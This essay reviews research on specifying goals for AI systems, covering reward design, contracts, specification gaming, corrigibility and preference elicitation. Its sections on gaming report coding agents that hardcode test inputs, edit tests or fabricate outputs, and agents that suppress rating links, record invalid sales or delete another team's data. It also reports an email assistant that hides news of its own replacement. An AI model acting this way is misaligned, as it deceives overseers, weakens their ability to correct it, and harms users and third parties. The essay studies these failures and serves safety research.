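The first premise holds better for queries than for large programs. Even for queries, no algorithm decides equivalence for every pair, and METR's maintainers rejected many working patches for being too long or ignoring a project's conventions, which no formal semantics covers. But the argument depends only on software being easier to check than broader goals, and it clearly is, since nobody has an equivalent of a counterexample database for a goal like "treat customers fairly".

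Much of the evidence for the second premise comes from tasks in which researchers deliberately removed information, so it can't show how common the gap is. SWE-chat is better evidence because its coding sessions are real, and many of them began with an instruction that omitted something necessary. The gap may be narrowing, since newer models do far better on HiL-Bench, but they improved by asking better questions, and a stronger verifier would not have helped them.

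The third premise has exceptions. An AI system that keeps a cold store below 5°C has a simpler goal than most SQL queries do. Broad goals can also be easier to satisfy, because a complaint may have many good replies while a revenue total has only one right value. But broad goals usually lack an agreed way to tell whether a given result is good.

Almost by definition, verification can't detect a requirement that the specification omits. The software cases show that such omissions matter in practice, even on small tasks with expert users. They don't show that nobody can specify broader goals well enough, or that the failures would be disastrous.

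### Why watching people is not enough

Instead of relying on written goals, an AI system could try to infer what people want from what they do, which engineers call *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't identify preferences.

Their model describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

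For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A planner that ignores R and always produces π will do. There is also a less trivial case. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats every reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Someone who perfectly maximises R therefore acts exactly like someone who perfectly minimises −R. Each row of the table gives one explanation for the shop manager's request to delete identical sales rows.

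| What the manager wants | How the manager chooses |
|---|---|
| An accurate revenue total | Sensibly, but in the mistaken belief that repeated rows are typing errors |
| A total that is too low, perhaps to save tax | Sensibly, knowing that the sales are real |
| An inaccurate total | By always doing what would best serve the opposite aim, with the same mistaken belief |
| Nothing in particular | By habit |

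Showing the manager the receipts would probably separate an honest mistake from tax evasion, if the observer assumes the manager acts sensibly. It wouldn't rule out the reversed planner or the habit, because both can be defined to fit whatever the manager does next. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

FlashFill faces a similar problem when millions of programs fit one example, and preferring simpler programs helps it a lot, but that doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The habit explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour, and the reversed one adds only two minus signs to the sensible one. The sensible explanation also has to specify which of the person's actions are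 mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible explanation is therefore probably longer than the absurd ones, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally rather than prove it.

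People nevertheless judge each other's intentions all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply these. An AI system needs such assumptions too. The theorem doesn't rule out good ones, but someone has to choose them or the training that produces them.

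### A written goal as evidence

Agents in the TiGanEval benchmark are told to treat instructions as evidence of what the owner needs. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had already worked out a mathematical version of this idea for robots in *Inverse Reward Design*. A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, and the robot uses those situations to judge how far it can trust each part of the reward.

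In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on a map of dirt and grass, and it later meets lava, which she never considered. The robot assumes that Alice is more likely to have written a reward if it leads to good behaviour on her test map:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the value of the resulting behaviour under the true reward, on the map Alice had in mind. β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards. Her map has no lava, so a reward that forbids lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there, and the robot can't infer anything about lava from the reward she wrote.

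The robot then has to act without knowing the true reward. Suppose a shortcut through lava saves 3 points of travel, and the true penalty for lava could be 0 or 100, so the shortcut is worth either 3 or −97. The researchers had their robot plan for the worst reward it still considered possible, so it would go around the lava.

They tested this on maps with 5% lava. When the robot using the method could recognise each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the reward literally often crossed it. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The robot using the method did worse because it considered only rewards that are weighted sums of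 the sensor readings, and these can't easily explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels.

The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the unknown terrain were worth either 0 or 100 points, the worst case would be 0, and the robot would have no reason to go there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer instead. Their method also needs the possibilities it considers to include the true reward or something close to it, much as AskWise can only ask about readings that a model has proposed. The method assumes that Alice's errors are random, whereas the shop manager's false belief would affect every rule the manager wrote about repeated rows.

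With this method, an agent told by the shop to "refund anyone who complains" would freely refund $40 orders like those the owner had in mind, but would check before refunding $20,000 to a company.

### Contracts with gaps

Lawyers and economists have long studied instructions that leave things out. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200, doesn't say what happens if the peas are rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions are incomplete for most of the same reasons as contracts, and that this is normal rather than a sign of careless design. The table pairs some of these reasons with cases from software.

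| Why contracts have gaps | Parallel in AI design | Case from software |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | The designer overlooks a side effect | A payment retry that charges customers twice |
| Working out and writing every term takes effort | The designer stops adding detail | A request to remove duplicates that doesn't say which copy to keep |
| A court couldn't verify some terms | Nobody knows how to reward some qualities | Code that passes its tests but that maintainers find hard to work with |
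| The parties expect to renegotiate later | The designer expects to revise the reward | A user who settles on a matching rule after seeing merged records |

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply *implied terms*. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box moved across a room and doesn't mention a vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around it, expecting to be blamed or charged for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase. A general rule such as "change as little as possible" is a poor substitute for implied terms, because how much the vase matters depends on the situation. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured people, breaking the vase is acceptable, except perhaps if it is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems to consult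 outside norms, as the worker does.

Another lesson from their comparison is that when a job includes something easy to measure and something hard to measure, rewarding the easily measured part more strongly can draw effort away from the rest. That is a reason to pay teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding them for test scores. An auto repair shop that pays mechanics for each repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary ones. In the same way, training a coding model harder to pass tests could make its code worse in ways the tests don't cover.

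Unlike an employee, an AI system starts with no separate interests, because its designer sets its goal. But if the reward it learns from differs from what the designer wants, the system and the designer can come into conflict during training or use.

### When a system searches for the gap

A system that tries many solutions and keeps the ones that pass the owner's checks can find weaknesses in those checks without anyone intending it to. A query with an ordinary mistake in it hasn't been selected for passing them.

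Suppose a set of tests wrongly accepts 1% of faulty programs. If 10% of the programs a model writes for a task are right, then about 92% of those that pass are right. On a harder task where only 0.1% are right, the same 1% error rate means that only about 9% of those that pass are right. A system that keeps trying until something passes will therefore usually return a faulty program on the harder task. Training on the test results makes this worse, because it rewards every program that passes, including the faulty ones.

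In *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, a system scores well by doing something its designers didn't want. In a well-known example, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the boat went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Coding agents now provide more practical examples.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file parser to an operating system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that check features one at a time. Hidden tests combine those features, as real users would. For a database system, the visible tests check joining and grouping separately, and the hidden ones use both in one query. The score of interest is the difference:

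gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap was at most 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution has under 10,000 lines of code, but it reached 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. Claude Code's average gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on how it searched for solutions. One agent wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs instead of a working compiler.

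Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking. The lookup table is clearly reward hacking, but an honest programmer would also produce a gap by building each feature separately and failing to fit them together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that lack of skill explains a good part of it. Whatever the cause, the visible tests mislead the person who receives the program.

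*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates cheating from lack of skill. It alters the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, for example by changing the expected answer from 2 to 3. Agents were told to follow the description, so they could pass only by violating it. GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench but 2.9% of those based on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents edited the tests after being told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test input, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. More capable models generally cheated more, the opposite of the pattern in SpecBench, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

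Small changes to the instructions had large effects. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% of the time when the instructions told it to stop and report any faulty test. For o3, the same change lowered the rate from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time with strict instructions, but giving it a way to hand the problem to a person reduced this to 9%. Some apparent cheating therefore comes from a specification gap, since the developer hadn't said what to do when the tests and the description disagree.

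Exploits also occur outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings, five of which don't involve code. In one, a model answers a company's customers and, at the end, sends each a link to rate the service. The model can get better ratings by leaving out the link when a customer is angry. In another, a model that is short of its sales quota can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model tested exploited the rules at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

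They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained models exploited the rules 32% to 170% more often. The average increase across models was 301% in coding settings but only 43% elsewhere, perhaps because much of the training used mathematics and code. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since the models without this training sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to exploit it.

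Exploits can make it hard even to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate is about 11 hours if exploits count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable.

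The newest models from some companies cheat much less than their rivals. In December, Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker that runs each model through 25 scenarios with opportunities to cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

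Cheating rates vary so widely among current models that frequent cheating can't be an unavoidable result of modern training. But a low rate on 25 scenarios doesn't show how a model behaves when an exploit is harder to detect. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The Gray Swan results are consistent with models either cheating less or avoiding detection.

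### What language models already know

The example of the robot and the vase dates from a time when AI systems contained almost no information about people. A current language model has learned that people don't like broken vases and that shop owners don't want to charge anyone twice. It has learned many of the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought AI systems would need to look up. It has probably also picked up many of the normative assumptions people share, because people constantly explain each other's behaviour in writing.

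The best reason to doubt that the problem gets steadily worse as goals become broader is that a short request conveys far more to a well-informed assistant than the same words would in a formal specification. A model that understands the purpose of a task can handle cases that nobody listed.

A model that knows what people usually mean can still fail in two ways. The user may mean something else, like the raffle organiser who wants every repeated ticket removed, or the model may know what the user wants and do something different. The agents in ImpossibleBench had a written description of the correct behaviour and an instruction to put it first. In the missing-article setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise a file, noticed that it was empty, read the grading program, and invented a summary in the required format. More knowledge of human intentions wouldn't have prevented that.

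### Correcting the system later

Most useful software has never had a complete specification. People use it and complain, and the developers fix it. An AI system might likewise need only to be good enough at the start and easy to correct. Corrections would then address the requirements that nobody could have written down in advance.

Economists similarly argue that when a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone must have the authority to decide, so the parties settle who that is instead of trying to list every case. For an AI system, the corresponding rule would give people the right to stop it or change its goal. AI researchers call a system that accepts such changes *corrigible*.

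Corrigibility is probably easier to specify than everything people value, but it still has to be specified. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, an email assistant sees a message in which a colleague recommends a better assistant to the user. The assistant can make its replacement less likely by marking the message as one to ignore, without refusing any order. A rule that only requires the assistant to obey shutdown commands would allow this. A better rule has to cover withholding information and probably persuasion, which is hard to distinguish from honest advice.

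Economists also distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to decide in practice. A shop owner may have the right to switch off an agent but no idea that it has stopped sending rating links to angry customers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to request human input could be a sign that it is aligned. They add that counting requests isn't enough, because a system could request input on harmless decisions and not on the others.

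An AI system that is uncertain about its goal has some reason to accept correction, because the correction is evidence about the goal. This supports inverse reward design, as long as the system stays uncertain. A system that becomes confident in the wrong goal loses this reason to accept correction.

### Proofs that cover the whole system

*Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* makes a more technical case for optimism. A program depends on the compiler that translates it for the machine and on the hardware that runs it. Each layer has its own specification, and a mistake in any of them could invalidate a proof about the program. The specification of a programming language can fill a book, so proving more layers correct might seem to give people more specifications to get right.

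The post argues that the opposite is true if engineers prove all the layers together. Suppose a program reads the 101st element of a list with 100 elements. The programmer assumes that this returns a harmless default value, but the compiler's specification allows anything to happen. Separate proofs of the program and the compiler could each succeed, but a single proof of the whole system would fail because the program relies on behavior that the compiler's specification doesn't guarantee. If the joint proof succeeds, any mistakes left in the middle specifications don't affect the final guarantee. People then have to trust only the top specification, which describes what the system should do, and the bottom one, which describes the parts that the proof takes for granted. The author has helped build an internet-controlled light bulb with a proof that covers all its digital parts, and a garage-door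 opener with a proof of its software.

This removes a large source of error and would also help with complex AI-written software. But the top specification for a garage door is short: it opens only for its owner. The post acknowledges that getting the top specification right would remain a challenge for advanced AI systems. In the shop, one proof could cover everything from the stored orders to the figure on the owner's screen, but it would still depend on someone's definition of revenue.

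Some researchers want comparable guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will respect the specification. For an automatic braking system, a specification such as "keep a safe distance from anything in front" is fairly easy to state, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. The model of the surroundings is harder to write. If it allows other drivers to do anything, some crash is always possible and the proof fails, but if it assumes that they behave reasonably, the guarantee doesn't hold when they don't.

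Critics doubt that anyone can write such a specification for safety in general. A definition of harm might be too vague to formalise, or precise on paper but impossible for a computer to evaluate, and a proof checker can't help in either case. The objection seems right for a goal like "do no harm", but it is weaker against narrow limits. A shop could require its payment software to block any refund above $500 that the owner hasn't approved. The limit would hold however the AI agent makes its decisions, and an engineer could prove that the software enforces it.

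The agent might then give an angry customer two refunds of $300. The proof would still be valid, because the rule limits each refund but not the total. Narrow guarantees can prevent particular kinds of damage, but a system under pressure to improve its ratings will tend to find the loopholes they leave.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A user can run a query on a copy of the data, look at the result and try again. Many of the methods that work for software depend on this, including clarifying questions that show the user two possible outputs. But an agent that sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file can't undo it. Its owner could preview the result only in a simulation, which might leave out whatever goes wrong in practice.

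The ask-or-guess rule is also harder to apply when a mistake could cause irreversible harm. The more harm a mistake could do, the closer to 100% a system's confidence must be before it acts without asking. An agent that applied this standard to every conceivable disaster would never stop asking, so people have to decide in advance which risks are acceptable. Users rarely have to make that decision for a database query.

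The comparison also assumes that one person's intent determines what is correct. The mailing-list user and the raffle organiser want different things from "remove duplicates", but each can have their own program, whereas a shop's refund agent has one policy for everyone. The owner wants to keep costs down, customers want their money back, and the staff don't want to deal with people the agent has refused. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a classic result in economics that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on each person's view of their own interests. Any such measure needs a collective judgement about which values to pursue. If the agent asks the owner whether to refund a doubtful claim, it will learn what the owner wants, but the customer would have given a different answer.

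## Could AI help people specify goals beyond software?

A shop owner's instruction to "refund customers who have a good reason" can be read in many ways, as can a request for "total revenue". Nobody can run two readings of a refund policy on a database and compare the results, so the closest substitute for a test input is a concrete case. Suppose a customer returns an unused lamp a day after the 30-day limit because they were in hospital. One reading grants the refund and another refuses it, so asking the owner whether to give the refund rules out one of them.

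Asking about concrete cases and comparing independent interpretations of the same text therefore still work. Proofs and automatic tests are much less useful, because a person, or a model acting in their place, has to judge what the policy means in each case.

### Interviewing people about their preferences

Since behaviour alone can't identify what people want, an AI system has to ask them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions. Each of the 388 participants considered one of three topics: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and made up cases for others to judge. A comparison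 group instead wrote a short paragraph about their preferences, which GPT-4 used to make its predictions.

The researchers scored each prediction by the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer. Interviews outscored written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions outscored paragraphs on all three topics, although the study was too small to confirm this for the moral topic. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less.

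For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu", so a single example showed that the written rule didn't match the participant's own preferences.

A much longer interview achieved less in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026). A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The adults then chose what to do in 25 moral and social dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

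| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| The ten opening questions and answers | 39.5% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

Follow-up questions tailored to each person did no better than fixed ones. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 453 of the wrong predictions and in 85% found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. Participants had described their values and fears in general terms, which were relevant to many of the dilemmas but rarely showed which option the person would choose. The sample is small, so the interviews could still have improved accuracy by up to about three percentage points.

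The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues' interviewer asked about stealing bread and then predicted answers on the same topic, while Su and colleagues' interviewer covered ten broad areas of psychology and never asked about the dilemmas. A shop owner who says "I try to be generous" has revealed little about the late lamp. Su and colleagues suggest asking about short scenarios that closely resemble the decisions being predicted. They haven't shown that this works, and the fixed questions in their study, which partly took this approach, didn't improve accuracy.

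A system could also infer people's values without asking about them. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model inferred values from casual conversations, and its results correlated moderately (about 0.58) with those from a standard questionnaire. When participants compared charts of the two sets of results without knowing which was which, 75% thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues also found that people viewed systems that ask for their preferences more favourably than ones that infer them from chat history or demographic data.

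### Finding the cases that written principles leave open

AI companies train their models on written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests where such principles conflict or give no clear answer. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set two values against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by half.

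Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most models diverged substantially on over 70,000. The requests were designed to be difficult, so these counts don't show how often ordinary users face such conflicts.

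Models from different companies follow different principles, so they can disagree even when each company's document is clear. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared five OpenAI models, using three models to judge whether each answer complied with the Model Spec. The judges found a problem with all five answers for 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and for 5.1% of the requests where the five models disagreed strongly. When very different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may not allow any good answer.

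The three judges also disagreed with each other. Any two reached the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and kappa for all three was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made the course inaccurate. OpenAI could settle this by stating in the Model Spec whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

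The method resembles TiCoder's search for a test on which candidate programs disagree. Here each model acts as one interpretation of the principles and the request is the test input, so a disagreement identifies a question worth asking a person. Zhang and colleagues connect their approach to "query by committee", an older machine-learning technique that uses disagreement among models as a sign of uncertainty.

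Like comparing programs, the stress test misses errors that all the outputs share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation of the Model Spec, which tells models to present perspectives from across the range of opinion, but a search for disagreement would have missed it.

People can do the interpreting instead of models. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask a group of raters whether a policy permits each of a set of cases. If x is the share who think it permits a particular case, then in a slightly simplified form:

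disagreement = 4x(1 − x)

Each case's ambiguity score is 0 if everyone agrees on whether the policy covers it and 1 if they split evenly. If nine out of ten people think a refund policy covers a case, the score is 0.36. The policy's ambiguity is the average over all the cases. To find revealing cases, GPT-5 receives two versions of a policy and writes situations that comply with one but violate the other. Scores from simulated raters correlated with scores from real people, but this was tested only on university speech policies. The score also depends on the choice of cases and raters, so it can be used to compare two drafts but not to certify that either is clear.

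A list of principles can be ambiguous even if each one is clear, because it may not specify how to combine them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) keeps the principles fixed and changes only how they are applied, for example by majority vote or by giving some priority over others. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that different ways of applying the same principles agreed only 73% of the time.

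### Leike's process for eliciting values

In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, outlined a complete solution. It would need a formal theory of alignment, "an adequate process to elicit values", training methods that produce fully aligned systems, and tools to prove that the systems are aligned. Leike thought the usual practice of paying people on the internet to rank a model's responses was clearly unsatisfactory.

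OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a small attempt at a better process. About 1,000 people ranked possible responses to sensitive requests, and a model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec and adopted several. The table compares this exercise with Leike's nine requirements.

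| Leike's requirement | OpenAI's exercise |
|---|---|
| Include all of humanity | Participants lived in 19 countries but had to read English |
| Favour no elite | About a third of participants lived in the US |
| Give everyone equal power over the outcome | OpenAI decided which changes to adopt |
| Stay independent of any company or single country | OpenAI ran it |
| Work within existing institutions | It fed into one company's internal review |
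| Adapt as values change | It was a first round, and OpenAI plans more |
| Let anyone see how it works | OpenAI published the data, but the review was internal |
| Be simple enough for most people to understand | Ranking answers is simple, but turning rankings into rules is not |
| Be quick enough to use | It led to changes in the Model Spec |

Leike acknowledged that it may be impossible for any process to fully meet all nine requirements, but pointed out that voting is still meaningful despite similar impossibility results. A sufficiently capable and aligned AI system might work out what an ideal process would conclude, but Leike expected most people to reject this substitute as illegitimate. The process would have to consult people from every group directly, perhaps through a chatbot that interviews them in their own language and records their values. Su and colleagues' results suggest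 that such a record might reveal little about what people would choose in particular cases.

### When the interview changes the answer

An interviewer can influence people by asking leading questions. *SparkMe* (2026) used a language model to check two AI interviewers for this, and the model gave its lowest rating to only two questions from one interviewer and three from the other. But neutral wording may not be enough to avoid influencing people.

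In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 adults to advise people facing dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner likes the current one. Before giving advice on one dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to help participants think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. Participants who talked with a model gave more weight to personal goals relative to social obligations than those who read the list, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The difference had nearly disappeared after the next task.

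In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations also shifted people's opinions when the model had no instructions to persuade them. Li and colleagues found no such effect in their interviews, but they had only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, so they could easily have missed a small one.

Using several interviewers wouldn't necessarily help, because all three models in Rahman and colleagues' study moved people in the same direction. The effect faded quickly, so it might be better to repeat the questions on another day and rely on the answers that stay the same, though the study didn't test this.

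Some people may have no settled view before the interview. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that most people will agree that AI should "respect autonomy", even if they have never thought seriously about it. The paper proposes asking about the same principle in two equivalent wordings and making people choose between conflicting principles. Someone who endorses autonomy but gives it up in every concrete case has not provided a useful specification. These checks could identify unstable answers, but they can't supply a missing preference. An interviewer could show the person cases that favour each side and record the resulting view as provisional.

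### Simulated people

Interviews with thousands of people are expensive, so researchers often have language models play the participants. In *PRISM-X*, 530 people from 52 countries compared four AI models, and GPT-4o then played each person in a matching experiment. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones. But they predicted individual judgements far less well than Kirk and colleagues' measure of people's self-consistency, and they talked about different topics from the real participants.

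*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, which made AI agents look more successful than they were with real people. In Li and colleagues' study, simulated people gave realistic answers about articles and email addresses but not about stealing bread.

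Simulating people may therefore be useful for comparing two interview methods early on, before testing them on real people. But it is a poor way to find out what a particular person values, and it can't replace real people in a process meant to give everyone a say.

### Groups that disagree

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collects about 15,000 criteria for judging a model's answers to 986 contested requests. Some criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary, and another is that it should give the Islamic context. A shorter version has up to four compatible criteria per request, but the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views.

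In tests of both versions on new answers, scores based on the criteria matched the group's average preference between two answers about 75% of the time, but an individual's preference only slightly more than 60% of the time (chance is 50%). A specification can therefore describe a group's preferences fairly well and still be wrong about those of many members.

Dong and colleagues studied two large public discussions and found that more ambiguous statements didn't attract broader support, even though vague wording might let each side read a statement in its own way.

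*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) trained a model on principles collected from the public. The model showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1,000 Americans took part in the project, and that the final list kept statements that reached a threshold of agreement within the different opinion groups. A threshold is a clear rule for what to include, but someone has to choose it, and it doesn't resolve the remaining disagreements. Hitzig and colleagues publish the full set of conflicting criteria alongside the short version, so that others can see what the short version leaves out. OpenAI suggests that future models could have several sets of defaults. That might work for the tone of an answer,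 but the shop would still have to make a single decision about the lamp.

### Checking principles that an AI system drafts

An assistant that turns interviews into a policy has to fill gaps, and its own tendencies can influence how it fills them. Zhang and colleagues found that where principles gave no clear guidance, Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to prioritize efficiency. Approval from the people interviewed is an imperfect check, because an assistant may write what they like to hear. Kirk and colleagues found that models became more sycophantic when trained on people's ratings.

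One safeguard is to have several models draft the policy independently. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, tried this with existing law by having nine models each turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. Another model matched the conditions that meant the same thing, and a solver searched for combinations of facts on which two trees gave different verdicts. A language model then rewrote some of these combinations as short scenarios for a legal expert to consider.

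For the EU's AI Act, the drafts split evenly on whether it prohibits AI that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators also disagree about this. Drafts with very similar structures led to different verdicts in many cases, so comparing their structures wouldn't have been enough to find these differences.

The study is good evidence that independent drafts and contrasting cases can reveal hidden choices, and it comes closest to finding a counterexample database for a written rule. But Vernie and Grabmair had no reference answers to check whether the conditions were matched correctly. If models from different companies write the drafts, a bias in one model's draft should show up as a disagreement, unless the others share it. A separate model could also describe the draft without seeing the interviews, as in claimcheck, and the people interviewed could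 then check the description. None of these studies tested either safeguard against a model that was trying to influence the policy.

Researchers have also tested revising rules later, though mainly for consistency. He and colleagues had a panel of models judge 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations against written rules, then revised the rules to reduce disagreement. The panel's judgements became significantly more consistent. Giving the models instructions for interpreting the rules, similar to the principles judges use for statutes, also helped. But a revision can make every model agree on a reading that the people who wrote the rule never intended. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't ask its participants whether the final proposals matched their views. For the refund policy, the owner could easily check this by looking at the late lamp again after each revision and saying whether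 the new wording gives the right answer.
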